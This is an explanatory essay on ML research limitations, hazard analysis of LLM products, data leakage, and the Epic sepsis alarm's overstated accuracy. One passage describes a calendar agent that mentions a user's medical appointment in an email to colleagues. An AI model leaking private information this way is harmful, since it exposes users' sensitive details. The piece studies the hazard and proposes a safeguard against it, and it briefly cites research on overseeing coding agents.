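
The two main explanations for missing limitations are that researchers don't notice them, or that they notice them but gain nothing by reporting them. Interviews tend to produce more evidence for the second, because people can admit to hiding a limitation but can't report one they never noticed. The exercises partly avoid this bias. One participant, a specialist in learning theory, was pleasantly surprised to recognise new limitations after reading the list of types, which suggests that at least some experienced researchers overlook limitations.

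Making the limitations section compulsory gave authors a new reason to write one without teaching them anything new. If nearly every author could write a section as soon as the rule came in, most earlier authors probably could have too. Incentives and habit therefore explain their silence better than a complete lack of knowledge does. The new sections are short and similar, which fits either explanation, because an author who can't find a paper's particular weaknesses will write something generic, and so will one who prefers not to disclose them.

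Authors have reason to be cautious about admitting limits, because many papers are rejected and it is hard to predict how reviewers will take an admission. ACL 2023 accepted about 21% of the papers submitted directly to it for the main conference and another 18% for a companion publication (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023, *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*). In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found that about 76% of initial ratings for ICLR 2027, another leading ML conference, were on the reject side. One reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

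A promise that reviewers won't punish honesty works only if reviewers know about it. In the survey by Rogers and colleagues, 13.4% of the reviewers who replied said they would probably never have time for reviewer training in any format. The pressure on reviewers has grown since. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) links this rise to brief and vague reviews. None of these figures measures whether candour lowers a paper's chances. Reviewers might trust a frank author more, and Smith and colleagues called for research on how reviewers respond to candour.

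A better test would ask authors to list confidentially, before submitting, every limitation they knew of. Researchers would then compare that list with the published section and with flaws that reviewers or later users found. Limitations that authors listed but left out of the paper would point to incentives, while flaws missing from both would point to a lack of skill. Smith and colleagues collected the right kind of evidence, worksheets and draft sections, but from only four survey participants, which is far too few. *BAGELS* pairs the limitations that authors state with those that reviewers raise, but without a confidential list it can't show whether authors overlooked a flaw or concealed it.

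An experiment could also test remedies. Organisers could give the exercises to a random half of authors and, separately, promise a random half that reviewers would score their papers before seeing the limitations sections. Lack of training would be the larger problem if the exercises alone led to more specific disclosure, and incentives would be if the promise did.

For now, the evidence for incentives is more direct, because several researchers admitted to holding back. But the two causes reinforce each other. When experienced researchers leave limitations out, beginners have fewer examples to learn from, and some of those beginners will later supervise students.

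### How a missing limitation reaches a product

Suppose the bridge team writes in its abstract only that the model finds 94% of cracks in concrete bridges, without mentioning the weather. A road authority wants to inspect more bridges with the same staff. Its engineers assume the 94% holds in any weather and start using the model in November. If half the cracks are in photographs of wet concrete, and the model finds only 60% of those, it will miss 23 of every 100 cracks overall instead of the six the engineers expected.

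The engineers might not have been able to work this out from the rest of the paper. In over half of the 60 papers that the *LimGen* researchers read, the stated limitation was not easy to infer from the main text, so readers of such papers depend on the authors to tell them about it.

*When not to use machine learning* (Carbone, 2022) describes a simple way to check whether test data resemble the data a model will be used on. The engineers could mix the paper's test photographs with their own and draw some at random. If they can easily tell which set a photograph came from, for example because only one set shows rain, the published score may not apply to them. The check works only if the bridge team has shared its photographs, and it would not reveal whether data leakage had inflated the score.

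Disclosure would help, but the engineers could still miss it. ACL's rules put the limitations section after the conclusion, while the headline figure is usually in the abstract. Some biomedical journals require limitations in the abstract itself, as Smith and colleagues note. Even if the engineers read that nobody has tested the model on wet concrete, they still won't know how it will perform there. They would need to test it on winter photographs in which inspectors had already marked the cracks. Carbone argues that a team shouldn't use a model if it can't check the model's performance in the intended setting.

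## Machine-learning engineers try hazard analysis

Even after reading a frank limitations section, a road authority has to judge what would happen if the detector missed a crack, which depends on who reads its output and what they do next. Safety engineers have methods for working this out. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) described two of these methods to people who assess ML products for a living and asked whether they would help.

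The 30 participants came from six companies, four of them large multinationals. Eleven were researchers, nine advised product teams or reviewed their systems, eight were managers, and only two were engineers. All had assessed several ML systems for social and ethical risk, which the study defines broadly as harm to users, society or the environment, but none was an expert in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues recruited people who already did this work, partly through their own contacts, so the average ML developer probably knew less about risk than these 30.

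### What they already did

The participants had no shared definition of what they were assessing. Some looked for harm to users or marginalised groups, some for breaches of their company's published AI principles, and fewer for violations of human rights. They usually began by listing possible harms, using published research and brainstorming about best and worst cases. Engineers measured accuracy, compared results across user groups and tried to provoke bad output. Some managers examined how a product team had worked. After launch, participants had no rigorous way to find harms that users, journalists or outside auditors didn't report.

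All of this is sensible, but a team can do it without describing the whole system. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write such a description. Another asked how to find kinds of risk they were not yet aware of.

Participants also had trouble getting anyone to act on what they found. The people assessing a system often had no power to change it. Companies judged product teams by their launches and researchers by their publications, and risk assessment slowed both. One ethics analyst said product teams resist fixes because "they just want to launch the product". Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but where a review was optional, some teams skipped it.

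### Scoring one failure at a time

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about refunds and can also issue them. An LLM reads the shop's policy page and the customer's order record, writes the reply, and sends instructions to the payment system.

To apply *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (FMEA), the shop's team lists what each part should do and how it could fail. The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team works first on the failure modes with the highest numbers.

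One of the chatbot's jobs is to state the refund policy, and it could get this wrong, for instance by telling a customer that the shop refunds worn shoes. The team scores severity at 6, because the shop will lose either money or a customer. It scores occurrence at 4, because the LLM sometimes fills a gap in the policy page with a plausible rule. Nobody reads the replies before they go out, and a false policy sounds as convincing as a true one, so the team scores difficulty of detection at 8. The product is 6 × 4 × 8 = 192.

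The team then adds a source check, a separate program that compares each reply with the policy page and holds back any that don't match. The LLM still drafts as many wrong replies, and any that get through do as much damage, so the first two scores stay the same. The detection score falls to 3, and the product of the three scores falls to 72.

Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that no check compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's live policy. Bajaj also classed 53% of 36 public AI failures as silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and Bajaj chose it, but the finding gives the shop a reason not to assume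 that it would notice a wrong answer.

The summary of the method in Rismani and colleagues' study reverses the detection scale. A high score has to mean that a fault is hard to detect, as it does in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how a hospital handles tissue samples during operations. Otherwise a fault would get a higher product for being easier to detect.

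The team might end up with these scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot states the wrong refund policy | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| The same, after adding the source check | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |
| Chatbot misstates how long refunds take | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Chatbot reveals every customer's bank details | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

By these numbers, the shop should worry more about misstated waiting times than about leaking every customer's bank details. The leak would be a catastrophe, but it is rare and easy to detect, and those two low scores reduce its product to 40. Multiplying the scores also has a weak basis, because they only rank faults. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as twice as bad.

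Hospitals have a simple remedy, which is to treat a fault as high-risk if either the product of its scores or its severity alone is high. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 hazard analyses of radiotherapy, three-quarters of which used FMEA, and many of the teams followed this rule. A Japanese team studying a treatment machine guided by MRI used it to flag 49 of 153 failure modes, including 18 on severity alone. The same rule would put the bank details near the top of the shop's list.

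A severity rule can't correct a bad guess about frequency. If the true occurrence score for a wrong policy could be anywhere from 2 to 6, its product before the source check could range from 96 to 288. One participant told Rismani and colleagues that it is often impossible to tell whether the chance of a social harm is 10% or 90%. The shop can estimate its frequency more easily, by putting a few hundred past questions to the chatbot and counting the wrong answers. It would have to repeat the count whenever the LLM changed.

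### Looking for unsafe combinations

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who thought Perrow was too pessimistic about preventing accidents. It rests on her idea that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026).

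The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. For the shop, these include paying money it doesn't owe and keeping money it does owe. Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The chatbot is a *controller* because it sends commands to the payment system. Paying a refund is one of its *control actions*. The order record provides *feedback* about what has already happened, and the chatbot acts on whatever that feedback shows.

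The team then takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. For "pay a refund", the answers might look like this:

| When the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The chatbot ends the conversation without paying a refund that the shop owes |
| Given wrongly | It pays for shoes that the shop has already refunded |
| Mistimed | It pays before the returned shoes arrive, and they never do |
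| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops after two instalments of a three-part refund, or goes on to pay a fourth |

Finally, the team looks for ways each of these could happen. Suppose a customer returns $80 shoes and asks for a refund at ten in the morning. The chatbot checks the policy and pays. At three in the afternoon, the customer asks where the money is. The payment system only updates the order record overnight, so the chatbot finds no refund on the record, checks the policy again and pays another $80.

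Every part of the system worked as its designers intended, since the chatbot followed the policy, the payment system carried out a valid instruction, and the record updated on schedule. A team looking for broken parts could easily miss the problem, and the source check wouldn't catch it because both replies match the policy page. An alert team might spot the problem during an FMEA, but Rismani and colleagues note that this kind of method leaves people to imagine the interactions themselves. STPA requires the team to ask what information the chatbot has when it acts. The shop could fix the problem by making the payment system reject a second refund on the same item.

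STPA's drawback is that it produces a long list with no scores to sort it. Hindmarsh and colleagues include a 2016 American study in which a team applied both methods to radiosurgery, a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy. The team listed 132 failure modes with FMEA and marked eight as high-risk. With STPA, it listed 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. The counts roughly indicate how much reading each method creates, but not which would have protected more patients.

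### Reactions after five minutes

Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They then discussed each method for ten minutes and asked participants how they would apply it to an ML system they had assessed before.

Participants strongly agreed that both methods offered a structure their work lacked. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few said it resembled the brainstorming they already did. Many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose. One research scientist valued it for revealing several points where a team could intervene. Many wanted to use the methods at an earlier stage of development than the one at which they usually got involved.

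Participants found that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people would interact with a product. It was also hard to apply to a large model, because the model's functions are spread through it and have no clear boundaries. They could easily name individual failure modes, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could name them all. STPA seemed to them to reduce social relationships to instructions and feedback, and some didn't know how much to include in the diagram, such as whether it should cover damage to the environment.

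Many participants' first thought was that their companies wouldn't adopt either method. A product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and said companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Participants were less familiar with STPA than with the other method, and they wanted evidence that it worked before they would explore it.

The participants gave first impressions and didn't complete an analysis, so the study can't show that they would have found more hazards with either method than with their own. They may also have been polite about ideas the interviewer had just explained. Their criticism is more credible, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. It also agrees with an earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues summarise. In that study, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing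 hazard analysis tools can't readily support ML systems, and blamed poor incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the effort involved.

The participants lacked knowledge that they considered useful, which supports the claim about training. But they also expected incentives to stop them from using it, and a course in STPA would not have given the ethics analyst any more power over a launch.

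Some decisions are also outside the scope of both methods. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make such software slightly safer, but neither could settle whether anyone should automate that judgement.

### When nobody can list the uses

Participants wondered how either method could work for an LLM or an image generator with no defined application. This is a serious difficulty, because hazards depend on use and can't all be identified from the system alone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start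 work.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, goes further and rejects FMEA for AI altogether. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so a component's failure rate is little help in understanding the mistake behind it. This is a good argument against treating a score like 192 as a measurement. It is a weaker argument against the list of failure modes, which the shop can still use to decide what to check.

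Khlaaf instead proposes defining the conditions in which an AI system should work, as safety engineers do, and then assessing the risks of each use within those limits. The shop could make its system small enough to analyse by restricting the chatbot to orders from the past year and refunds of up to $200, and passing everything else to staff.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had to limit the scope of their analysis when they applied STPA to a text-to-image model. "Use of the demo" was too vague to analyse because they couldn't tell which hazards anyone could control. They instead chose a single use, in which an artist makes and publishes a storyboard for a video. The artist controls the prompts and the decision to publish, and a filter can block harmful images.

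They also applied STPA to two medical systems and found that its steps worked for all three, with some changes. One change was to add a type of scenario in which a model changes after release, through retraining or wider use, and its safeguards no longer fit. The refund chatbot has this problem if it depends on another company's LLM, because an update could alter its answers without the shop changing anything. The work also took time. For one of the medical systems, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months.

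The developer of a general-purpose model can't repeat this for every business that might build on it. McDermid and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus more on testing what a model can do than on where people will use it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that these tests establish only that a capability exists, not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls listing every possible harm intractable and instead sorts hazards into broad categories.

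A developer can still analyse its own organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to look for gaps in how a typical AI company might oversee its own coding agents.

The methods therefore apply much better to a particular product, and to the organisation around a model, than to the model alone. The shop knows how refunds work but can't see inside the LLM, and the LLM's developer has never heard of the shop's overnight updates. If the National Academies committee gets the new engineering discipline it wants, that discipline will need a way for the two to share what they know.

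### Trials on language models

Researchers have chosen narrow tools for most of the recent trials. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies STPA to a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The researchers used an LLM to do much of the listing and made the judgements themselves. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the app, from hikers to local businesses, along with 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took the LLM a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers then merged the hazards into 50.

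Some of the 50 hazards are useful, such as the app recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing safeguards rather than dangerous states. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the hazards, and they didn't test how often any of the 50 occurred. But when they analysed their own safeguards, they found that they had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app without making sure that anyone would regularly look at it.

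*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an interaction hazard. A calendar agent has tools to list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody has attacked the system, and each of the three tools has worked as designed.

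Doshi and colleagues used steps adapted from STPA to derive a requirement that such emails leave out private information unless the user allows it. They turned this into a rule that a program outside the LLM could enforce by blocking the email. They then built a mathematical model of the agent and had software search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them.

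That result is stronger than a long list of hazards, but it applies only to the mathematical model. A working agent would also need correct labels on its data, since the rule can't protect an appointment that nobody has marked as private. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that does everything.

FMEA has had more mixed results. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to sort problems in a system that is already running. The researchers, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, gave an early version of an auditing agent 120 bundles of invented documents, some with planted errors, and monitored 220 runs. Their severity rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automatic tracking, cutting the number that needed human review by a factor of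 43.

However, the monitors couldn't distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues explain that faults in the connections between the agent's stages hid the errors. They reasonably conclude that a team should repair those connections first. FMEA can rank only the failures that a person or monitor has noticed, so until the connections are repaired, a short list of findings for review isn't evidence that the agent's audits are correct.

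Other researchers are trying to make FMEA focus less on individual parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version that covers poor procedures, people's tendency to trust automation, and communication failures between AI agents. A team using it would be more likely to find the double refund, but would still have to think of that particular combination.

These trials show that people can apply the methods to LLM products and find problems the designers had overlooked. They don't show how much harm the methods prevent, because none of them compared products whose teams had done a hazard analysis with similar products whose teams had not. Most of the people doing the analysis were researchers who already knew the methods. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried out their guidelines on students in a graduate course on responsible AI, but they used the trial to improve the guidelines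 rather than to measure what the students could find.

Hong and colleagues hope LLMs will help ordinary developers do hazard analysis without extensive training. This would reduce the effort, but someone would still have to judge which of a thousand suggestions matter, and the LLM may leave out an important one. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains ML, warns that no hazard analysis technique can replace human expertise or guarantee that every hazard is found. Developers would also need permission to spend time on hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues observe that when the medical device and car industries adopted safety engineering, regulation and the companies themselves also changed.

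## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Epic Systems, whose software stores the patient records at more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly.

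The first version is a fairly simple ML model. It combines data such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates throughout a patient's stay. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital that switched it on years later assumed it would work as well on different patients.

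### One right alarm in eight

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the model's scores with the outcomes of about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. They measured the model's *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

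An AUC doesn't show how many alarms are right, which matters more to a nurse. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays at Michigan, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so in 1,000 typical stays, 70 patients would have it. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its *sensitivity*), so it would catch 23 of the 70 and miss 47. It raised no alarm for about 83% of patients without sepsis (its *specificity*), so the other 17% of those 930 patients, about 158 people, would get a false alarm.

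| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*. The model's overall accuracy would obscure how many alarms are false. It classifies 795 of the 1,000 stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alarm would classify 930 correctly.

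Doctors often recognise sepsis without an alarm, so not all of the 47 missed cases went untreated. The Michigan researchers also didn't measure whether the model harmed anyone. The effect on staff attention is clearer. People who have to check eight patients to find one case may start to ignore the alarm, a problem known as alert fatigue.

### How random data can look predictable

Data leakage probably explains part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. It is easiest to understand when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. One textbook example, used in a University of Michigan statistics lecture, starts with 50 samples and 5,000 predictors.

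Suppose the samples are 50 patients, half of whom have a disease, and each predictor is a coin tossed once per patient. Heads means "ill" and tails means "well". The coins have no connection with the disease, so each should match the diagnosis for about 25 patients.

A research team first compares all 5,000 coins with the 50 diagnoses and keeps the 15 that match best. With so many coins, about 16 will match at least 35 of the diagnoses by luck, so the chosen ones look impressive. The team then uses 40 of the patients to build a model, a simple vote among the 15 coins, and holds back the other 10 to test it.

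Each chosen coin is right for about 71% of the test patients, because the team picked it partly for matching those patients. A majority vote of 15 such coins is right for about 95% of the test patients, but it will be right for only half of new patients.

The team's mistake was to choose the coins before splitting the data. If the team had set the ten test patients aside and chosen coins using only the other 40, the test score would have been about 50%. Repeating the split with a different ten patients each time, a common method called cross-validation, doesn't help if the team has already used all 50 patients to choose the coins.

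scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, a guide for users of a popular ML programming library, demonstrates the same effect with 200 samples and 10,000 random predictors. The mistake is harder to spot in real research. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a team that wants to predict cancer from 1,000 measurements of gene activity and starts by picking the 20 most significant genes. That can feel like tidying the data, but it is already part of building the model.

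### An alarm that follows the doctor

The sepsis model had a different kind of leakage. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that Epic had used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as having sepsis, and when.

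Suppose a patient develops a fever at 2:00 pm. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:10. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so its score jumps and sets off the alarm at 2:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A test that counts any alarm before 3:00 as a success will record this one as a warning 40 minutes early, even though the doctor had ordered antibiotics ten minutes before the alarm.

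Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the Epic model's score depends on its later predictions. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of those predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
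| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The last row therefore matters most to a doctor hoping to learn something new, and in that row the model did no better than chance.

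Leakage explains at most part of the fall, because the record contains less information early in a stay and any model would predict less accurately then. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model relied on what clinicians had already done.

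This case stretches the usual definition of leakage, in which a model uses information it would lack in practice. The antibiotic order is in the record when the model runs, but it arrives too late for the prediction to be useful. An engineer who checked only whether each input was available would have found nothing wrong.

The problem also appeared outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) describes a test in two county emergency departments in Houston, where the median warning time was zero minutes and about 8% of alarms were followed by sepsis within six hours.

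### The same error in hundreds of papers

Leakage is also common in published research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers, from 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of ML. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 studies in total.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four involve not keeping the training and test data separate, such as by choosing predictors before splitting the data or leaving copies of the same record in both sets. Another is using an input that reveals the answer. They cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it, which is much like predicting sepsis from antibiotics. The other three involve test data that don't represent the cases a claim is about, for example because they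 come from the same patients as the training data.

By May 2024, the count had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a web page that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain. A review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a review of brain imaging found them in 18 of 122. These figures don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the reviewers chose their papers in different ways. The true total is probably much higher, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

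Kapoor and Narayanan did check the code and data in one area, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had reported that complex ML models far outperformed older statistical methods, but all four papers that made this comparison contained leakage. After correcting it, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models did not do substantively better than decades-old methods. They note that nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

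Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the causes in a later post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. They write that researchers can avoid the vast majority of such errors if they know what to look for, which is good evidence that training could help. Their own interest in the subject began in a graduate seminar on the limits of prediction, which Narayanan co-taught and Kapoor took. They think the biggest cause is hype, however. Researchers who expect ML to work well tend to adjust a model when it scores badly and accept the result when it scores well. They also blame the pressure to publish and the lack of reward for exposing bad studies.

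Expertise is not complete protection either. Narayanan reports having made several such errors in his own applied work and expects to make more.

### What the buyers could have known

Hospitals had useful evidence two years before the Michigan study. The University of Colorado's health system licensed the model in 2017 and compared it at five hospitals with the warning score the system already used. Bennett, Russell and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, reported the results in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019).

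Epic's model had a higher AUC than the existing score (0.73 against 0.62), and more of its alarms were right (44% against 33%). But it typically reached the alarm threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that the model didn't run in emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. Even so, a buyer who noticed the delay had reason to ask whether doctors would learn anything new from the alarm.

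The share of alarms that were right, 44%, also depends on how common sepsis is. In the Colorado data, sepsis occurred in 18% of stays, judging by diagnosis codes, and the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of about 81%. At a hospital where sepsis occurs in only 7% of stays, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 46 correct alarms and 180 false ones per 1,000 stays, so only a fifth of its alarms would be right. The calculation is simple, but people have to know to do it.

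Buyers could also have asked Epic how it decided which past patients had sepsis, when it considered sepsis to have begun, and how many alarms came after a doctor's order. None of these questions requires access to the model's code. A hospital could get its own answers by running the model for a few months with the scores hidden from staff, then comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. Unlike a patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home, a hospital has thousands of records with known outcomes.

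Hospitals still had strong reasons to use the alarm. The federal government judges them on how they handle sepsis, and the alarm came from a company that already supplied their records system. They also got little feedback on how well it worked. Nothing appeared on the screen when the alarm missed a patient, and an alert that came just after a doctor had ordered antibiotics could easily look like confirmation that the model worked.

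Training would probably have helped some buyers find the problem, but it is less certain that they would then have rejected the model. The Colorado results also showed that the model beat the score it was meant to replace, so a hospital could reasonably have chosen it despite its flaws.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about workload, but the threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have caught even fewer sepsis cases than the third caught at 6. A higher threshold also couldn't have improved the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

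Epic's other main argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an early alarm could have helped them a great deal. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alarms in nearly 7,000 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each patient. Some hospitals might accept that workload, but they would need to know the figure before deciding.

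The company also said customers had "complete transparency" into the model, while the Michigan researchers were concerned about how little outsiders could see. Singh told IHPI that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUC slightly, to between 0.80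 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions.

False alarms are still common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of alarms were then correct. Michigan's figure was the lowest, still about one in eight, though the model now catches far more cases. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

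These results may make the alarm look slightly better than it is. The alarms were live during the study, so they could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that Wong and colleagues used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. They also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not test whether the new alarm saves lives.

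The way researchers score an alarm can greatly change the results, even when the model stays the same. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning. They first scored each stay once, as most researchers do. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every true one.

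This method favours the model in two ways. If a patient gets three false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method leaves Monday's alarms out of the count. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, after a median of about five hours in this study, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the model raised 24 false alarms for every true one.

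They then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue by silencing the alarm for eight hours after it went off. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which then muted the useful one. Hazard analysis is meant to catch this sort of interaction, where the model and the muting rule each work as designed but together can hide a warning the doctor needs.

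By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Ignorance probably doesn't fully explain this, since the criticism was widely reported and Epic offered a better version. The effort of switching may have contributed, but the figures don't include the organisations' reasons.

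### How many hospitals test on their own patients

A model's performance can vary between hospitals and over time. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, another IHPI statement, reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. When Covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, as Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients and repeat the tests over time.

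Many hospitals that use predictive models don't test them on their own data. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, based on a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, 44% had checked for bias, and 79% used models from their records supplier. Hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test locally.

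Hospitals that build models probably also have staff who know how to test them. A small rural hospital that buys a finished model has less expertise and money, but its patients may differ more from those whose data the developers used.

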